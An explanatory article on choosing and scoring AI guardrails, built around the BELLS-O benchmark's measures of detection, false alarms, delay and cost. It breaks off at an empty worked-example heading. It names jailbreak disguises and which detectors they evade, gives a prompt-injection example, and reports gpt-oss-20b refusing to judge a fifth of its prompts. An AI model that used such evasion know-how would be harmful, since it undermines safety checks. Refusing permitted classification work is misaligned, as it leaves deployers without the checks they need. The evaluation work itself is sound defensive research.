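# Turning AI safety benchmark results into deployment decisions

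## Guardrails and the numbers used to compare them

A guardrail is a system that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and flags those it classifies as harmful. Most guardrails are separate from the model, so a company can add or replace one without retraining the model. Some are small models trained only for this task, while others are large general-purpose models instructed to look for harm.

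A company choosing a guardrail typically has a model, a shortlist and a table of scores. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails from 17 developers on four measures: how many harmful items each one catches, how many harmless ones it flags, how long a check takes and what it costs. The paper uses two imaginary guardrails to show why choosing is difficult. The first catches 95% of harmful requests, costs $1 per call and adds three seconds. The second catches 90%, costs $0.001 per call and adds 0.1 seconds. Over a million requests, the first costs $1 million and the second $1,000, yet a ranking by accuracy puts the first on top.

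### Where a guardrail sits and what it looks for

An input guardrail checks each request a user sends to the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to run this check. The software can wait for the check to finish before starting the model, which adds the guardrail's full delay to every request. It can also start both at once, which hides much of the delay but wastes money on the model's answer if the request fails the check.

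An output guardrail checks the model's answer before the user sees it. This gives it more information than an input guardrail has, but the company has already paid to generate the answer.

Agents, meaning models that browse, open files and operate other software, need checks in more places because they read a lot of text that users didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover web search results, files, memory and material from connected services, so text that a person didn't write can trigger a flag in their conversation. NVIDIA calls a check on retrieved text a "retrieval rail", in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Such a check can reject or alter a passage before the model sees it. Developers can easily leave gaps in coverage. In OpenAI's developer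 kit, for example, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and OpenAI advises developers to put further checks next to the tools that can do damage.

A guardrail in any of these places may have to detect one or more of three things. *Harmful content* is text that requests or supplies something on a list of forbidden subjects. The *BELLS-O* list has 11 categories, ranging from chemical and biological weapons to academic cheating. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that the model will answer what it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might encode the request, present it as role-play or place it among innocent questions. *Prompt injection* is text containing instructions meant to override what the deployer or user asked for, such as a line in a web page that instructs an email assistant to forward the user's mailbox.

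The boundaries between these tasks affect the scores. People sometimes wrap a harmless request in a jailbreak prompt. Waibl and colleagues test for harmful intent, so they label such a prompt harmless and count a false alarm when a detector reacts to the jailbreak text. A company that wants to know about every attempted jailbreak would label the same prompt as one to flag, and the same detector would score much better.

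Guardrails also differ in how they are built. A *specialized guardrail* is a model trained for safety classification, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers usually train these models on a fixed set of categories. A company whose policy covers something else may have to retrain or relabel. A *general model used as a guardrail* needs only a prompt. In *BELLS-O*, the prompt asks whether a text is harmful and tells the model to answer only 1 or 0. Rewriting a prompt is much easier than retraining a classifier, but general models tend to be slower.

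### What happens after a flag

A flag only shows how the guardrail classified the text, and the company decides what its software does next. The bluntest response is to block the answer and show the user a fixed message instead.

Another is to hand the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 5, such as a request to write an exploit, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice saying so. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, with GPT-5.2 as the fallback.

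The software can also stop and wait for a person. In OpenAI's developer kit, an agent that is about to cancel an order or run a risky command can pause until someone approves or rejects the action, then resume where it stopped.

Finally, the company can log the flag and do nothing else. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a "detect mode" for this. Its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using this mode to try out settings before they affect customers. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a related service that returns a score between 0 and 1 and lets the company decide how to respond.

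This choice strongly affects how much harm a mistaken flag does. A security researcher who gets an answer from a slightly older model loses little. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that enough suspicious activity can temporarily cut off a whole organization's access to a model if the organization does not identify its users individually. It also says that the system may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

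### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A yes-or-no check has four possible outcomes. The guardrail can flag a harmful item (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN, or simply a miss). It can flag a harmless item (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). Three ratios of these counts do most of the work:

- The **detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags: TP / (TP + FN).
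- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP).

The detection rate covers only harmful items and the false-positive rate only harmless ones, so neither changes when the mix of the two changes. Precision, however, depends on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is harmful, which is probably small on most products.

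Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and runs a guardrail with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests are harmful, so precision is about 8.7%, and more than nine in ten flags are on harmless requests. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same guardrail would have a precision of about 99%. For even half of its flags on this traffic to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%, a tenth of its current rate.

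A miss in the top row does not always lead to harm, because the model behind the guardrail may refuse the request itself. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks, therefore separates how often an attack gets past the guardrail from how often it also draws a harmful answer from the model. Guardrail catches can overlap with model refusals too, which is the main point of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026). If the model would have refused nearly all of a guardrail's 950 catches anyway, the guardrail is preventing little harm. To measure how much the guardrail adds, a company has to record guardrail blocks and model refusals separately. Anthropic reports both to developers under the same "refusal" label, with another field that identifies the classifier responsible, if there was one.

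### What F1 and AUROC leave out

Many tables combine these rates into one number, most commonly **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails on reasoning models, takes a high F1 to mean that a guardrail blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. That interpretation holds for the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test. The guardrail in the example above has an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced test set and 0.16 on the live traffic, although its behavior is the same.

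F1 also weighs misses against false alarms in a way that no deployer chose. When F1 is close to 1, one more miss lowers it by nearly as much as one more false alarm, so it doesn't help a company that fears one kind of error far more than the other.

The trade-off matters because many guardrails can be adjusted. They give each item a score and flag everything above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Guardrails built on language models often answer with a word and show no score, but *TWGuard* (2026) recovers one from the probability that the model gave to the first token of its answer. A guardrail's *operating point* is the share of harmful items it catches and the share of harmless items it flags at one fixed threshold. A company always deploys a guardrail at one operating point.

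**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes all thresholds at once. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) gives the formula in its most readable form:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N} \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Here *P* is the set of harmful items, *N* the set of harmless ones and *s* the guardrail's score. The formula gives the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless item in which the harmful one scores higher. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

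Two guardrails with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose guardrail A ranks 90% of harmful items above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below them all. Guardrail B ranks every harmful item above 90% of the harmless ones but below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the company can tolerate only a 1% false-positive rate, A is the better choice because it catches 90% of harmful items and B catches none. If the company can tolerate 10%, B is better because it catches every harmful item, while A still catches 90%.

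For this reason, many evaluators now report the **detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate**. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports it at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that most prompts in realistic traffic are harmless and even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) uses stricter limits, and argues that letting a model reason before its verdict can improve average accuracy but lower detection at the settings used when false alarms must be rare.

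A real guardrail's catch rate can drop steeply at low false-positive rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tests one guardrail on 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. The guardrail caught 68% of them at a 10% false-positive rate, 24% at 1%, and none at 0.1%. After further training, a version of the same guardrail caught 89% at the 1% setting, but it also flagged 9.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, compared with 0.4% for the original. The 1% setting did not reflect this increase because the researchers had set it using WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

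A fixed false-positive rate means little without knowing which harmless text it was measured on. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets the threshold on one group of harmless prompts and reports the detector's actual false-positive rate on a separate group, once with prompts from a curated public dataset and once with prompts from real users. A threshold can also become outdated when the underlying model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) checks whether the false-positive rate at the old threshold has doubled or halved after such an update. AUROC does not reflect this change because it uses no threshold.

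### Delay, running cost and the Pareto frontier

*Latency* is the time a check takes. Half of all checks finish within the median latency, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile. Users complain about the slowest 5%, which take longer than that. An average can misrepresent both the typical check and the slowest ones. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, averages 0.21 seconds in *BELLS-O*, but it takes about 0.03 seconds on five datasets and 1.1 seconds on a sixth, which contains long prompts. Where a guardrail runs alongside the model, the more useful figure is the extra delay, which Wang and colleagues define as the response time of the whole system with the guardrail minus the time without it.

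*Running cost* is the money spent on computing or API fees for one check. Tables usually quote it per 1,000 checks.

With four measures on the table, a company can at least throw out the options that lose on all of them. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every measure while beating them on at least one. GPT-5.2 drops out this way as a detector of prompt injection in *BELLS-O*. PIGuard catches 92.1% of the injections against less than 70% for GPT-5.2, flags less harmless text, answers in about a sixth of the time and costs about a sixteenth as much. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the evaluators had asked GPT-5.2 to look for harm and not for injection.)

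A guardrail on the frontier can still be very bad. A program that flags every request has a perfect detection rate, no delay and no cost, so no real guardrail can remove it from the frontier. The same is true of a program that flags nothing.

Choosing between sensible options can be just as hard. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, catches 95.6% of the injections PIGuard was tested on, but it flags 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% for PIGuard. Their average latency is the same. Both cost less than ten cents per 1,000 prompts, and Lakera Guard is free at the tier tested. Neither is better on every measure, so both remain candidates.

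At those rates, if 0.1% of a million requests were attacks, Lakera Guard would stop 35 more attacks than PIGuard and flag about 141,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 4,000 for each extra attack stopped. The 35 is uncertain, since Waibl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in detection between the two. If 10% of requests were attacks, Lakera Guard would flag about 36 more harmless requests for each extra attack stopped, which a company guarding something valuable might accept. The frontier is the same in both cases, so to choose between them, a company needs to know its own base rate of attacks, how much it would pay to stop one attack, and how much it would pay to avoid blocking one legitimate request.

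## Measuring detection, false alarms, delay and cost together

Detection rates from one test are hard to combine with delays from another because the prompts, hardware and scoring rules differ. Waibl and colleagues avoid this problem by running all 33 guardrails through the same software and recording detection, false alarms, delay and cost for nearly every one.

The researchers test each specialized guardrail only on the job its developer built it for, and they test a few of the general models only on attacks. In total, they test 24 systems on input moderation, 23 on output moderation, and 19 on jailbreaks and prompt injection. They exclude Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because Anthropic runs these around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. The results therefore cover guardrails that another company could install.

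### What the tests contain

| Task | Dataset | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input moderation | In-house requests | 1,100 | 300 |
| Output moderation | In-house requests with answers | 1,000 | 300 |
| Jailbreaks | In-house | 5,507 | 899 |
| Jailbreaks | BET | 8,233 | 836 |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 |
| Jailbreaks | In-the-Wild | 1,364 | none |
| Prompt injection | deepset | 263 | 399 |
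| Prompt injection | Malignant | 199 | 1,367 |

The input set has 100 harmful requests for each of the 11 categories. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with a model that has no safety training. Two researchers approved every request. They kept only clear cases and left out requests that reasonable people might disagree about, so the false-positive rates measure errors on plainly harmless text.

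For the output set, they gave the same requests to a model instructed to answer as harmfully as possible. They left out the hate speech prompts because most are statements, and the answers tend to agree with them without adding anything.

The in-house jailbreak set starts from 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless. The researchers disguised each one in several ways, such as encoding it in Base64, translating it into a language that models handle poorly, wrapping it in a role-play, or placing it inside a block of XML or a list of innocent questions. BET (Behavior Elicitation Tool) combines several disguises in one prompt. The researchers applied 843 combinations of its 148 building blocks to 11 requests. The remaining four datasets are public.

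Every attack in the tests is a single message, so the tests don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation. The researchers also left out attacks that software had optimized against a particular model, because a guardrail's score on them would partly depend on which model the attacker had targeted.

### How the researchers timed and priced a check

For the timed run, the researchers sent prompts one at a time. They ran most of the specialized guardrails on a rented Nvidia H100 processor and counted only computing time. They called the other systems, including every general model, over the internet from one server in the United States, so those times include network delay. This difference favors the specialized guardrails, but it doesn't explain their whole lead. Among systems called over the internet, the specialized ones were still about three times as fast on content moderation.

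For a system with an API, the cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the provider's list price. For a local system, it is the computing time multiplied by the rent on the processor, which was $2.39 an hour. A check by Qwen3Guard-8B, a specialized guardrail from the Chinese developer Qwen, takes 0.19 seconds, so 1,000 checks cost about

$$1{,}000 \times 0.19 \times \frac{\$2.39}{3{,}600} \approx \$0.13$$

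This assumes the processor handles one request at a time and is never idle. A busy service that processes many requests together would pay much less per request.

Some general models did not always give a usable verdict. gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, failed to give one on about 20% of the input prompts, mostly because it refused to discuss them. The researchers exclude such replies from the detection and false-positive rates, and they consider a guardrail that declines a fifth of its traffic unusable, however accurate it is on the rest. A company reading a table of these rates should ask how many replies were excluded, because its own software will have to handle them.

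### When a lead in detection means something

The best detection rates lie within a few points of each other, so some of the order is luck. To find out how much, the researchers use McNemar's test, which compares two guardrails on the same harmful prompts and ignores every prompt on which they agree. If *b* is the number of prompts that only the first guardrail caught and *c* the number that only the second caught, the test statistic is

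$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A large value would be unlikely if the two guardrails were equally good.

Qwen3Guard-8B caught 34 harmful requests that PolyGuard-Qwen, another specialized guardrail, missed, and it missed 12 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught. The statistic is 9.6, and a result that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Against Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model from Mistral, the counts were 46 and 25. Qwen3Guard-8B's net lead is almost the same, 21 requests instead of 22, but there were many more disagreements, so the statistic is only 5.6, with a chance probability of 1.8%.

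*BELLS-O* compares the five systems with the highest detection rates on each task, two at a time. With ten comparisons, at least one difference is fairly likely to look significant by chance, so the paper requires a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, Qwen3Guard-8B beats PolyGuard-Qwen but not Ministral 3B, even though the latter two both average 92.9%. The paper's "top group" is the leader plus any of the next four systems that it does not significantly beat.

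Two systems in the same top group aren't necessarily equally good. The 95% interval for Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over Ministral 3B runs from 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points, and a difference near the upper end might matter to a company that cares a lot about misses. The groups are also based only on detection. On jailbreaks, the only guardrail in the top group also flags most harmless prompts.

### Results by task

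The table shows the leaders and some useful alternatives. Costs are in dollars per 1,000 prompts sent one at a time. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, delays and costs are averages over the datasets for both tasks.

| Task | Guardrail | Kind | Detection | False positives | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Specialized | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
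| Input | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Input | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Output | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Output | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Specialized | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| Output | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
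| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| Jailbreaks | PIGuard | Specialized | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| Injection | Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Injection | PIGuard | Specialized | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| Injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |

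Qwen3Guard-8B labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and its strict mode counts "controversial" as harmful. On content moderation, strict mode matches the best general models on detection, flags none of the 300 harmless items in either set, and takes a fraction of the time. Ministral 3B has a slightly higher detection rate on outputs, but it flags about 21 of the 300 harmless answers.

Specialized guardrails vary too widely for this result to justify trusting them in general. Their detection rates on input moderation range from 94.9% down to 18.3% for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. Meta's Llama Guard 4 catches 70.4%, and OpenAI's free moderation service catches 74.1%. Most of the general models do better than all three.

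Several general models perform much better on outputs than on inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 catches 64.6% of harmful requests and 92.1% of harmful answers. The harmful answers in this test are unusually blatant, so the gap may be smaller with real answers, but it is large enough that a company using such a model should test it on both inputs and outputs.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness in one category. GPT-5.2 catches 89.5% of harmful requests overall, including 99% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 67% of those about self-harm. Ministral 3B catches 96% of the self-harm requests. These figures are rough because each category has only 100 prompts, but a gap of almost 30 points is too large to attribute to chance. A company running a mental-health service would choose badly if it relied on the overall rate.

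The jailbreak false-positive rates measure how often a system flags harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, such as an ordinary question inside an elaborate role-play. Lakera Guard flags 81.9% of these requests, compared with a still-high 20.3% of the plainly worded harmless requests in the input set. GPT-5.2 flags 15.9% of the wrapped requests and 0.3% of the plain ones. A company whose users rarely write anything resembling a jailbreak would greatly overestimate its false alarms if it multiplied its traffic by the jailbreak rate. The jailbreak rates are more relevant to a company whose customers write fiction or build games.

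### Why the best kind of guardrail changes with the task

Waibl and colleagues suggest that specialized guardrails do well when the task stays close to a fixed list of subjects. A small model can learn what a request for a weapon or a scam looks like, and extra general knowledge adds little. Jailbreaks change the appearance of a request while keeping its meaning, so a guardrail that has learned what attacks look like will flag harmless text that looks similar and miss harmful text that looks different.

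The results for individual disguises fit this explanation. PIGuard flagged every harmful request buried in JSON, XML or Markdown, but it also flagged every harmless one. LLM Guard, an open-source tool from the company Protect AI, did the same with requests drawn as pictures made of text characters. PIGuard caught less than 7% of harmful questions placed among innocent ones, where the format looks normal. GPT-5.2 caught about 93% of those and flagged only 1% of their harmless counterparts.

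The general models also react to format, though. GPT-5.2 flagged 48% of the harmless requests buried in structured text. This mistake is understandable, since some of the wrappers contain instructions to ignore safety training, but it means the two kinds of guardrail differ only in degree.

No kind of guardrail handles text pictures well. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of the harmful ones. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught at least half but also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones, respectively.

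Newer and larger models mostly don't detect more jailbreaks, although they should if general knowledge is what helps. In a comparison of six pairs of models, each from the same family, the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 has a false-positive rate of 12.5% against 15.9% for GPT-5.2, and a detection rate of 86.4% against 90.5%. A model that became more reluctant to flag anything would show the same pattern, so these pairs are weak evidence of better judgment. The clearest improvement is in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has about the same detection rate as Sonnet 4.5 but a false-positive rate of 14.4% instead of 25.6%.

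Two specialized detectors are far ahead of the general models on prompt injection, but most of their lead comes from one dataset. The lead seems to contradict the explanation, because an attacker can disguise an injection as freely as a jailbreak. On the deepset collection, PIGuard catches 85.2% of injections and GPT-5.2 catches 36.5%. On the Malignant set, the figures are 99.0% and 96.0%. Many of the deepset injections try to make a model do something fairly innocent, and the researchers had asked the general models whether each text was harmful. A model that correctly answers "no" about a harmless injection is therefore scored as missing it. The comparison shows that a company should not use a general harm prompt to detect injections, but it doesn't show that general models would do badly if they were asked to look for injections.

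### How the advice changed

Over two years, overlapping teams produced quite different recommendations. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) presented BELLS, the predecessor of the current benchmark, and found that asking a leading general model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than any of the specialized products they ranked. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926 out of 1, and the best specialized product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. The title refers to the idea that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods tailored to one problem.

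The specialized products in that test were a mixed group. NeMo was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard are built to spot attacks, but the test also included harmful questions asked directly, and LLM Guard caught at most 3.3% of those in any category. That result matters to a company that expects one product to stop everything, but it is weak evidence about guardrails made for content moderation. Llama Guard 4 was the only guardrail of that kind in the test, and the researchers gave it only the direct questions.

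The 2026 benchmark adds Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian and several similar models, and tests each model on the task it was built for. These changes probably explain most of the reversal on content moderation, because the two benchmarks tend to agree where they overlap. Llama Guard 4 is still well behind the leading general models on direct requests. LLM Guard still does badly on jailbreaks, catching about 63% of them and flagging about half of the harmless prompts. The 2025 conclusion was reasonable for the products tested but too broad for specialized guardrails in general. Mariaccia and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to other products.

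The advice on cost also changed. Waibl and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covered 28 systems and described specialized guardrails as five to ten times faster and about ten times cheaper on content moderation. In the current version, they cover 33 systems, put the speed advantage at about five times, and conclude that cost depends more on how a company runs the guardrail than on which kind it chooses.

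The figures in the current version show why a single ratio can't describe the cost difference between specialized guardrails and general models. On output moderation, Qwen3Guard-8B costs about an eleventh as much as GPT-5.2. On input moderation, it costs twice as much as gpt-oss-120b. Part of the reason is that API prices already reflect the savings from processing many customers' requests together, while the price for a local guardrail assumes one request at a time. Running Qwen3Guard-8B on large batches of input prompts cut its cost from $0.13 to less than half a cent per 1,000, which makes it much cheaper than gpt-oss-120b. Whether a specialized guardrail is cheaper for a company therefore depends on its traffic and on which general model it is considering instead.

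The conference abstract's only finding about attacks is that leading general models detect more jailbreaks with fewer false alarms. The current version reports prompt injection results separately, and specialized detectors perform better on those. A company worried about malicious web pages could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the abstract.

The underlying measurements have been steadier than the summaries. Waibl and colleagues compared their detection rates with those from a run about six months earlier. For 17 of the 22 systems with input moderation results from both runs, the rate had changed by no more than two points. Most of the larger changes came from how the researchers had set up the systems or read their answers.

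### Composite scores and separate scores

BELLS combined its measures into one number. The score gives a quarter of the weight to detection of direct harmful requests, a quarter to detection of disguised ones, and half to the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail lets through:

$$\text{score} = 0.25\,D_{\text{direct}} + 0.25\,D_{\text{disguised}} + 0.5\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

Here *D* is a detection rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. The weights look balanced, and a guardrail that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as one that flags nothing. LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing nearly every direct request, largely because it flagged no harmless prompts and so received the full 0.5 for that half of the score.

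The formula also gives a one-point rise in both detection rates the same weight as a one-point fall in the false-positive rate, though nobody chose that trade-off. In the earlier example of a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, one point of detection is 10 harmful requests and one point of false positives is 9,990 harmless ones. Ranking guardrails by the score on this traffic therefore means accepting 999 false alarms to avoid one miss. If 10% of the requests were harmful, it would mean accepting only nine. Either ratio might suit some companies, but only by coincidence, because the formula doesn't account for how they weigh misses against false alarms.

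Adding delay and cost makes this worse, because someone has to put seconds and dollars on the same scale as percentages. If a ranking scores each system's delay relative to the slowest system on the list, adding one very slow system makes the others' delay scores more similar and can change their overall order.

CircleGuardBench, a benchmark from the company White Circle, combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks in one score. Waibl and colleagues object that such a score hides which guardrail is best for a company with a particular limit on delay, so they report their four measures separately. But their project's public leaderboard ranks guardrails by default on an equal-weight combination of all four, according to CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the documentation for the test software. Visitors can change the weights and see the Pareto frontier. This is a sensible compromise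 for people who use those controls, but anyone who reads only the default ranking still gets a composite score with arbitrary weights.

The survey of jailbreak defenses by Wang and colleagues also reports security, efficiency and utility separately. It measures utility by the false-positive rate, and efficiency by the delay and graphics memory that the guardrail adds. Memory matters to a company that runs its own models, because a guardrail that doesn't fit on the same processor as the main model requires another one. It is irrelevant to a company that pays for an API, and the survey doesn't measure monetary cost.

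The larger difference is that Wang and colleagues test security with the guardrail and a working model together, while Waibl and colleagues test the guardrail alone. Testing with a model comes closer to measuring harm, but the result may change when the company replaces that model. Testing the guardrail alone makes comparison easier but leaves out the model's own refusals. A company with many guardrails to choose from could use results from guardrail-only tests to make a shortlist, then test the remaining ones with its own model.

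### Who runs the benchmarks

Commercial interest is easiest to see in the AI Guardrails Index, which covers 24 systems in six categories and reports delay as well as F1, as few earlier benchmarks did. Its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells guardrails, and Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own products lead most of the categories. This doesn't make the numbers false, because a vendor may honestly build its product and its test around the same idea of what matters, which will help the product score well. A buyer can still learn from how the other systems compare with each other, since the publisher has less to gain from their order. For CircleGuardBench or any other company's ranking, a buyer can likewise check whether the publisher sells something on the list and whether it chose the weights.

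GuardBench, a public benchmark from 2024, combines 40 safety datasets and is independent of the vendors. But it predates most current guardrails and does not report delay or cost.

The *BELLS-O* team does not sell a guardrail. Its members come from a mentoring program called the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, Graz University of Technology and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a safety organization in Paris. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Researchers can also have a stake in their earlier conclusions, but Mariaccia, the lead author of the 2025 paper, helped to write *BELLS-O*, which narrows that paper's main claim.

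Even an independent benchmark involves judgment. Lakera Guard did poorly on jailbreaks mostly because the benchmark counts a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, and a vendor of jailbreak detectors could reasonably have decided otherwise. A company can use the published datasets and code to apply its own labels and recalculate the rates. The code's license permits only noncommercial use, so a business would need to ask CeSIA for a commercial license.

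### Scoring defenses for agents

None of these figures measures how well a guardrail protects an agent. Waibl and colleagues exclude agents because a fair test would need a range of models and tools, while their method tests a guardrail on its own, without a model for it to protect.

Testing an agent requires a set of jobs, such as booking a trip or sorting a mailbox, and a set of attacks planted in the material that the agent reads. *Attack success* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Task completion* is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's job. The evaluator needs to measure both with and without the defense, since agents resist some attacks and fail some jobs even without it.

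Attack success on its own is misleading, because an agent that can't do anything is safe from hijacking, and so is one whose guardrail blocks every web page. Suppose an unprotected agent completes 80 of 100 ordinary jobs and falls for 40 of 100 attacks. One defense reduces successful attacks to 5 and completed jobs to 75. Another reduces successful attacks to 1 and completed jobs to 50. The second defense is better on attack success alone. It prevents four more successful attacks than the first in every 100 attacked runs, but loses 25 more jobs in every 100 ordinary runs. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, the second defense loses about 6,000 more jobs for each additional attack it prevents.

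A false-positive rate for single texts can't replace task completion, because an agent goes through many checks in one job. If a guardrail wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless texts and the agent reads *n* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If each job involves 20 texts, then at the false-positive rates from the prompt-injection test, PIGuard would raise a false alarm in about 6% of jobs and Lakera Guard in about 96%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster on certain kinds of page, which would reduce the number of affected jobs.

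The effect of a false alarm depends on the software around the agent. If a flag ends the job, every false alarm is a failed job, but if the agent can skip the flagged page and find the information elsewhere, it may still complete most of the affected jobs. Two companies using the same detector and threshold could lose very different amounts of work, so an agent's developer has to measure how many jobs the whole system completes. The evaluator should also record how many jobs the agent completes while under attack, because a defense that stops the run whenever it finds an injection lets an attacker shut the agent down at will.

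## Calculating the expected cost of each decision

Detection, false alarms, delay and running cost are measured in different units, so a company can't add them together until it gives each a monetary value. It can then calculate the average cost per request under each guardrail and pick the cheapest.

Running cost is already in dollars, so the company needs three more prices. The *price of a miss* is what it would pay to avoid letting one harmful item through. The *price of a false block* is what it would pay to avoid blocking one harmless item. The *price of latency* is what it would pay to remove one second of delay from one request. These prices are hard to estimate, but the arithmetic is the same whatever they are.

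### The formula

The *expected cost per decision* is

$$E = c + \lambda L + \pi(1-D)M + (1-\pi)FB$$

- *c* is the running cost of one check.
- *L* is the delay in seconds, and *λ* is the price of latency.
- *π* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *M* the price of a miss.
- *F* is the false-positive rate, and *B* is the price of a false block.

The company pays *c* and *λL* on every request. The product *π*(1 − *D*) is the chance that a request is harmful and gets past the guardrail, and (1 − *π*)*F* is the chance that a request is harmless and the guardrail blocks it.

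Having no guardrail costs nothing to run and blocks nobody, but it lets every harmful request through, so its expected cost is *πM*. Blocking every request costs (1 − *π*)*B*. Both are worth calculating, because a guardrail that costs more than either of them isn't worth having. A guardrail beats having none when

$$\pi D M > c + \lambda L + (1-\pi)FB$$

or in words, when the harm it prevents is worth more than its running cost, its delay and its false blocks.

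The formula treats correct decisions as free, which isn't true if, for example, a person reviews every flag. A simple fix, described in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020), is to subtract the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the error. Suppose a miss does $20 of damage, a false block loses $0.05, and each review costs $2. Catching a harmful request then costs $2, so the net cost of a miss is $18. Letting a harmless request through is still free, so the net cost of a false block is $2.05, the lost $0.05 plus the review. It is easy to count the same money twice, for instance by charging $0.05 for a lost request and also crediting $0.05 for each request served.

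The expected cost of a miss also depends on how often the model itself refuses. If a harmful answer does $100 of damage and the model refuses 80% of the harmful requests that get past the guardrail, the expected cost of a miss is $20.

A single price also hides differences between kinds of harm. If a company cares more about some categories than others, it can replace the miss term with a sum over categories:

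$$\sum_k \pi_k(1-D_k)M_k$$

The cost assigned to each kind of miss can change which model is the better choice. In the input test by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 missed 1% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 33% of those about self-harm. Ministral 3B missed 5% and 4%, respectively. If the two kinds of request are equally common, GPT-5.2's misses have the lower expected cost only if a missed weapons request is at least seven times as costly as a missed self-harm request.

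### A worked example

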